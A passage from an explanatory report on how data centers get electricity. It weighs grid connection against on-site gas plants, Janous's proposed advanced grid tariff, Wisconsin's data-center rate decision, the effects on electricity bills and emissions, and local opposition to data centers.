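The 1,500 megawatts is the most that the equipment could produce, so it may not always cover the first phase's 1,300. When wind and sun are scarce, the site also depends on batteries and on the utility's other plants. Janous did not say how the total was divided among wind, solar and batteries, or how much of it was running. His example is good evidence that a utility will count renewable power and storage toward a gigawatt-scale connection, but it doesn't yet show how well the combination copes with a record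 peak in demand.

Cloverleaf has promised to pay for the power upgrades for its planned campus in Piedmont, Oklahoma, so that local electricity rates don't rise, according to Baxtel's *Cloverleaf*. The campus would have its own substation and could open in 2028, with expansions through 2033. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, lists it at 500 megawatts.

Paying for a substation gets a data center connected to the grid but doesn't add capacity to help the utility meet peak demand. Google's agreement with the utility OG&E, for three other Oklahoma data centers, covers both connection and capacity. According to Hoodline (2026), Google will pay all the connection costs and contribute its share of the power generation that the sites need. It will also pay its contracted charges even if it uses less electricity than planned. A data center can also get credit for capacity by helping to enroll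 homes and businesses in programs that cut demand, which Hledik and colleagues call "bring your own distributed capacity".

### Janous's case against private power plants

Janous's main objection to running a data center on its own gas plant is that the owner has to build far more than it uses. He starts with 100 megawatts of computers. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 120, and spare generators bring it to about 150. But data centers rarely run at their limit, so the average demand might be 90. At his figure of $2,700 a kilowatt:

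- 150 megawatts × $2,700 a kilowatt = $405 million;
- $405 million ÷ 90 megawatts = $4,500 for each kilowatt used.

A utility avoids much of this waste because its customers share the spare plants and do not all reach their own peaks at once.

Janous estimates that power from such a plant in Texas would cost $150 to $200 a megawatt-hour, while a neighbor on the grid might pay a market price of around $20. As he acknowledges, the $20 leaves out the cost of transmission and distribution. The higher figure also looks steep given his own construction costs. Suppose the owner recovers 12% of the cost each year and spends $35 on gas for each megawatt-hour:

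- 12% × $4,500 = $540 a year for each kilowatt used;
- $540 ÷ 8.76 megawatt-hours = about $62 a megawatt-hour;
- $62 + $35 = $97 a megawatt-hour.

The 12% and the $35 are invented. With the same fuel cost, though, the owner would have to recover about 22% a year to reach $150, which might be reasonable for a plant that a developer wants for only a few years.

Either way, cost isn't the deciding factor. Kann pointed out that, by the logic of Janous's own watt-bit spread, a developer should gladly pay more for power that comes sooner. Janous agreed that many would.

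His other objections are about speed. Data centers have to wait for turbines, and gas pipelines get congested just as power lines do. He says a data center that leaves the electricity grid for a gas plant then depends on another grid, the pipeline network.

He is even more doubtful about on-site nuclear power and sees no credible argument for it in the next couple of decades. A new reactor would usually take longer than the grid connection it was meant to replace. Owners would also want to see a new design run for perhaps ten years before trusting it with a data center worth tens of billions of dollars. He and Kann both support new reactors that supply the grid, where one plant's failure matters less.

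### Why developers build them anyway

Sheldon Kimber, who founded the energy developer Intersect Power, makes the best case for on-site power. In an interview with Latitude Media in early 2025, he said that sites with their own generation could be larger and open sooner than ones that relied on the grid alone. Intersect was developing two sites in the Texas Panhandle, one of three gigawatts and one of more than a gigawatt. Both would have gas, wind and solar power, with room for batteries. They would also have grid connections but could run without the grid.

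Kimber and Janous disagree less than this suggests. Kimber also thinks most places have plenty of energy in most hours and that the difficulty is meeting peak demand. He called large combined-cycle gas plants "silly" for this purpose and preferred simpler ones that fill in when wind and solar fall short. Many of his customers still wanted a grid connection eventually, as insurance. The main difference is that Kimber thinks the grid is "broken" and should be optional, while Janous thinks developers give up on it too early.

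Another advantage of on-site power is that one company can make all the decisions. Janous's approach might need a utility to upgrade its lines, a regional operator to approve a virtual power plant, and thousands of customers to join it. "This is where my argument maybe falls apart," he told Kann. The United States has about 3,000 utilities, and its regional grid operators have different rules about what counts as capacity. Janous would like software that could list, for any point on the grid, the cheapest resources that would let a data center connect there, in a form the utility would accept. In 2025 he did not know of any that did this well, and Latitude Media noted that nobody had yet carried out his approach at scale.

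A virtual power plant might take months to set up, but if a utility spends three years deciding whether to count it, a developer with gas turbines on order could open its data center first. This is a serious weakness, because speed is the main advantage Janous offers. He said in 2026 that the equipment was easy to deploy and the market rules were the hard part. He thought the reverse was true of giant power plants.

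In 2026, developers planned to use both on-site power and the grid. Nvidia said in March that many gigawatt-scale AI projects were turning to on-site generation and storage because the usual connection process was too slow. In West Virginia, Nscale planned to start with 2 gigawatts of its own generation and grow to 8. But Nvidia also warned that staying off the grid permanently could leave equipment underused and raise costs. It recommended that projects use on-site power until they could connect to the grid, which the same equipment could then help supply. Nscale also said that, once connected, it would send power to the grid on days of high demand.

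Oklahoma lets data centers build their own power plants, but most of the projects announced there planned to work with local utilities, according to Kiowa County Press' *Some data centers are building their own power plants*. Elsewhere, on-site power intended as a temporary bridge may be used for much longer. Golin said in March 2026 that some developers were signing 15-year contracts for improvised on-site power because the transmission they needed in places such as central Ohio would take even longer.

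## What does this growth cost other customers, the climate and local communities?

Janous wants data centers on the grid, where they share power plants and lines with other customers. Those customers may then have to share the costs.

### How utilities earn their profit

A regulated utility earns its profit on its rate base, the investments that regulators let it charge customers for. If regulators allow a return of 7% a year, a $1 billion power plant earns the utility $70 million in its first year, on top of recovering the plant's cost. Sensors that let existing lines carry more power might cost $20 million and earn $1.4 million. Payments to households that cut their use at peak times usually count as running costs, which the utility passes on to customers without a profit.

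Janous told Latitude Media in 2024 that utilities have wanted to spend as much on infrastructure as they could. He expects them to accept cheaper upgrades now, because a utility that can connect data centers years before its neighbors will win more of them. That makes sense for a utility looking for customers, but one like AEP, which has far more requests than it can serve, has less reason to compete.

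### The advanced grid tariff

Janous proposes an advanced grid tariff that would let utilities charge for faster access to power. He modeled it on "green tariffs", under which a customer pays extra for a particular kind of power. Google used one in Nevada to get electricity from Fervo's geothermal project.

In Janous's version, the utility looks for investments that would let it connect customers in, say, 2027 instead of 2030. These might be long-lasting batteries or adjustable line ratings that it had planned for later. The customers who want power sooner cover the whole cost through higher demand charges, which depend on the most power a customer may draw rather than on how much energy it uses.

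Suppose a utility spends $300 million to connect a 500-megawatt data center three years early, and recovers 12% of that each year:

- 12% × $300 million = $36 million a year;
- $36 million ÷ 500 megawatts = $72,000 a megawatt each year.

A data center that costs $25 million a megawatt to build and equip can easily afford this. Kann thought the new equipment should also benefit other customers, through lower bills or a more reliable supply, and Janous agreed.

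If the data center closed five years into a 15-year payback period, the utility would still have at least $200 million to recover, and its other customers might have to pay. Janous therefore wants developers to commit more money before a utility builds anything for them, and he told Latitude Media that this should apply to Cloverleaf too.

Janous praised AEP for requiring customers to pay a minimum amount whether or not they use the power. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved such a rule for AEP's subsidiary there. For up to 12 years, new data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for. Janous says the hyperscalers dislike these terms because they can't predict their demand that far ahead.

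### Wisconsin's rate for very large customers

People in Wisconsin have debated these questions in detail, partly because of the Port Washington site that Cloverleaf prepared. The utility We Energies has to supply both that campus and Microsoft's near Racine. The two campuses together would use as much electricity as all of the utility's residential customers, according to Sierra Club's *Wisconsin residents and clean energy advocates urge public service* (2026).

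In March 2025, We Energies proposed a special rate under which each data center would sign a contract to pay for particular power plants. One option let a data center pay only 75% of a new plant's cost. Other customers would pay the remaining quarter, plus fuel, and in return would receive the revenue from selling spare power when demand was high. According to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*, the utility argued that other customers would still pay $1.5 billion less under this option than if data centers paid the ordinary industrial rate.

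Consumer and environmental groups replied that other customers should not pay for these plants at all, even if that meant giving up the revenue. They also objected that the rate applied only above 500 megawatts, which left out data centers that would still be among the state's largest electricity users.

The Citizens Utility Board, which represents households and small businesses, was also worried that data-center companies could go bankrupt. We Energies wanted to exempt these companies from posting collateral if they had a credit rating of at least BBB and enough assets. In *Direct Testimony of Steven Kihm* (2026), the board's chief economist pointed out that Moody's had confirmed a slightly better rating for the energy company Enron 34 days before it went bankrupt. He argued that by the time a company's rating falls, it may be unable to find a bank to guarantee its debts.

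Wisconsin's Public Service Commission approved the rate in April 2026 but changed most of the disputed terms. Its *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026) lists many of the changes, and WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* gives the contract length the utility wanted.

| Term | We Energies' proposal | Commission's decision |
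|---|---|---|
| Smallest customer covered | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Minimum contract | 10 years | 15 years |
| Share of a new plant's cost | As little as 75% | 100% |
| Credit rating that avoids collateral | BBB | A- |
| Utility may waive collateral | Yes | No |

The commission could do little about the cost of transmission lines, because federal regulators control how the lines' owners divide it. One commissioner estimated that We Energies' existing customers would pay $63 million by 2027 for lines that data centers need, and nearly $100 million by 2028. As a stopgap, the commission set a minimum transmission payment for each data center, based on its expected demand.

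Wisconsin's rate protects other customers much as Janous's tariff would, but it does not reward the utility for connecting a data center early, which was the main point of his proposal.

In June 2026 Cloverleaf joined We Energies and the site's new owner, Vantage, in asking the commission to loosen one of these protections, the collateral rules, as the environmental group Clean Wisconsin (2026) noted in its response. They also wanted an exception for Oracle, which will use the Port Washington campus and had a BBB credit rating. The rules could cost Oracle more than $100 million a year, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026).

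We Energies argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before anyone else was at risk. Within days of the request, Oracle's shares fell by as much as 12%, cutting its market value by up to $72 billion. Oracle was not made insolvent, but the drop made the commission's caution look reasonable.

Oracle also sued the commission in June, as a backup to the request. The commission let the request lapse in July, and Oracle dropped its case in August, as Kiefer (2026) reports in *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*. By then the ratings agency S&P had lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

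Janous had asked for proof that developers had access to billions of dollars, and Oracle could provide that proof. But his company supported weaker guarantees when stricter ones threatened a project it had started.

Electricity bills in Wisconsin are still going up. In April, We Energies asked to raise rates by 9.2% over two years, partly to build power plants for data centers. The commission approved a smaller increase in November, according to Kiefer (2026) in *We Energies customers face another rate hike*.

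### Does growth lower rates?

Janous says that "load growth is good for everyone" in the long run. Many of a utility's costs are fixed, so each customer's share should shrink as sales grow. For example, a utility that has to recover $1 billion from sales of 10 million megawatt-hours charges $100 per megawatt-hour. If new data centers buy another 2 million megawatt-hours and add $100 million in costs, the average falls to about $92.

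Recent history supports him. According to the American Public Power Association, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024. But data centers may choose states where power is getting cheaper anyway.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to rule this out using the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. That length helps predict where data centers get built but, they argue, doesn't separately affect today's electricity prices once they account for population and the size of the economy. They estimate that data centers lowered the average household's rates by about 6% from 2019 to 2024. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor, so the exact figure is less certain than the direction. Two of the three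 researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies help fund.

The researchers warn that a shortage of supply could reverse the effect. *AI for AI* (2026) makes the same point about the Berkeley study, which covers years when demand grew modestly and existing plants had capacity to spare. This is awkward for Janous because, if he is right that usable power is now scarce, evidence from when it was plentiful isn't much of a guide to the next few years.

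According to Utility Dive (2026), average electricity rates rose 2.6% more than inflation in 2025, which left them 3% higher than in 2019. Nearly all of the increase since 2019 therefore came in that year, though more expensive natural gas was part of the reason.

The clearest warning about higher bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available at peak demand. Every winning plant gets the same price, so when data centers raise that price, households pay more for the capacity they were already using. For the year starting in June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 a megawatt-day.

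PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction without current and expected data centers. It found that they had added $9.3 billion to the cost, or 63% of the $14.7 billion total. That is roughly $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay much of it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) says in its summary slides that "the past may not be a prelude" and gives PJM as the example.

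Smaller effects may appear elsewhere. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates in some counties rose slightly, on average, after the first data center arrived. In Texas, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) finds that reinforcing the grid accounts for the smaller part of the added cost to households. It also cites a federal projection that wholesale prices there could rise by nearly 80% by 2027 if data-center demand is high.

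The advanced grid tariff leaves a serious gap, since a data center can pay for every battery and wire it needs and still raise the market price of electricity for everyone else. Janous's other proposals help more with this, because a data center that stays off the grid at peak times adds electricity sales without adding to the demand that sets PJM's capacity price.

### One project and a national rush

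In 2026, Kann suggested to Janous that a data center that pays a well-set price for electricity could lower rates in its own area while the building boom raised them nationwide. Data-center developers compete with utilities for transformers, gas turbines and fuel, and utilities pass the higher prices on to their customers.

"I think that's right," Janous told Latitude Media. He said the country had expanded its grid for a century without raising prices, but now had to rebuild supply chains that had shrunk while demand was flat. He called the result "short-term pains", though he forecasts that the shortage could last into the early 2030s, which could mean years of higher bills.

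Janous thinks the industry can afford to protect people from much of the increase, for instance with credits on their electricity bills. He argues that private power plants would make the problem worse. Someone at the turbine maker GE Vernova told him about a one-gigawatt data center that needed 2.6 gigawatts of generators, batteries and other equipment.

### Microsoft's climate target

In late 2019, Janous joined the meetings where Microsoft's executives worked out how to become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than the company emits. By 2024 he thought big technology companies' climate targets were "probably not achievable" on time. He said nobody had planned for AI, the long waits to connect new wind and solar farms, or the pandemic's effect on supply chains.

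Janous believed the companies had also become less strict about carbon-free power. A few years earlier, he said, "zero carbon energy day one" was becoming a condition for opening a data center. Now they wanted power right away and a plan to make it carbon-free at some point. He had left Microsoft when he said this, so it was an informed outsider's impression.

Microsoft had just reported that its emissions had risen about 30% since 2020. In its 2025 sustainability report, the increase was smaller, at 23.4%, even though its energy use had grown 168%. Most of the increase came from its suppliers, including those that make its chips and the steel and concrete for its buildings.

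The gap between the two figures is less informative about the power grid than it seems. In its total, Microsoft takes credit for the clean electricity it buys under contract, even if a data center is running on power from a gas plant at the time. These contracts have kept its reported emissions from growing as fast as its electricity use but have not brought it close to its target.

### Is clean power faster and cheaper?

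Janous told Axios in early 2026 that the lower-carbon way of powering data centers was "actually better, faster and cheaper". In the same interview, he said some of Cloverleaf's projects used gas plants that run only at peak demand.

These positions are compatible if the plants run as rarely as he suggests. A 200-megawatt gas plant that runs for 100 hours a year produces 20,000 megawatt-hours, about 1% of what it would produce if it ran all year. It would burn somewhat more fuel per megawatt-hour than an efficient plant, but its total emissions would be low.

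The electricity for the rest of the year matters much more. Janous wants to use spare capacity on the existing grid, and on many grids much of that is gas and coal plants that now sit idle for part of the day. If a data center makes them run longer, emissions rise even without a new plant. His approach is low-carbon only if the developer also adds enough wind, solar or other clean power. He says Cloverleaf is doing this in Oklahoma, where it is arranging all the new generating capacity for a small city-owned utility, including wind, solar and batteries.

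The claim that this approach is cheaper is fairly strong when the alternative is a private gas plant, because such a plant needs so much spare equipment. Whether it is faster depends on the utility and its regulators. Janous gave Axios no costs or completion dates for comparison. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, called Cloverleaf "an example of data center development done right" because it relies mainly on clean power, storage and flexible demand.

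### From red carpets to pitchforks

Janous says communities used to welcome data centers eagerly and now oppose them angrily. He dates the change to September 2025, based on Politico's monthly polls, and is puzzled that no single event caused it, whereas the Fukushima accident turned people against nuclear power. Watten and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which about 70% of Americans opposed having a data center near them.

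Janous attributes opposition to data centers to the size of the new projects, exaggerated fears about water, and a dislike of AI itself. He says people who object to an auto factory may at least like cars, whereas many people dislike both the data center and the AI it runs.

Developers' secrecy has added to the distrust. Janous says Cloverleaf does not sign nondisclosure agreements with government officials, and he supports Pennsylvania's move to discourage such agreements. But Cloverleaf often starts work on a site before it has a buyer, so it can't tell residents which company will end up there, and some residents see this as more secrecy.

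Openness has not always overcome local opposition. Cloverleaf dropped at least one project in Wisconsin after opposition grew, though Janous told Axios that the company still hoped to build in that region.

Janous has said of some opponents, "I can't fix the emotions around this," but the objections in Wisconsin were often quite specific. In the Sierra Club's account, residents wanted full information and no risk of paying for the data centers, and one statement said "Big Tech should pay its fair share." The NAACP's *Comment regarding 6630-TE-113 Application of Wisconsin Electric Power Company* (2026) complained that companies had planned many of the projects "without the input of the communities" and without enough thought for the possible harm.

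Some of these complaints led to changes. The commission removed the 75% option that critics had attacked, and one commissioner credited "large and loud engagement" with getting the utility and the transmission company to look for a fairer way to divide the cost of new lines. The incoming Democratic leaders of Wisconsin's legislature want new rules for data centers but oppose a moratorium, according to WisBusiness' *MON AM News* (2026).

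### Quincy, Washington

Janous often cites Quincy, a farming town where Microsoft built its first data center in about 2007, as an example of what a town can gain. He says the town now has a $150 million school and is building a $15 million aquatic center, and that unemployment has fallen from about 29% to 6%.

The 29% unemployment figure is doubtful. The federal government does not publish regular unemployment rates for towns as small as Quincy, but it does for the surrounding Grant County, where the yearly average peaked at roughly 11% after the 2008 financial crisis. Janous may have been thinking of Quincy's poverty rate, which was much higher than its unemployment rate.

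Data centers pay a lot of property tax, so they could well have helped Quincy pay for a school and a pool. But Washington State has given up some revenue by exempting many rural data centers from sales tax on their equipment. Quincy also had nearly 20 years to adjust as Microsoft built up to what Janous guesses is about a gigawatt. He acknowledges that developers now ask towns to accept that much in 18 months.
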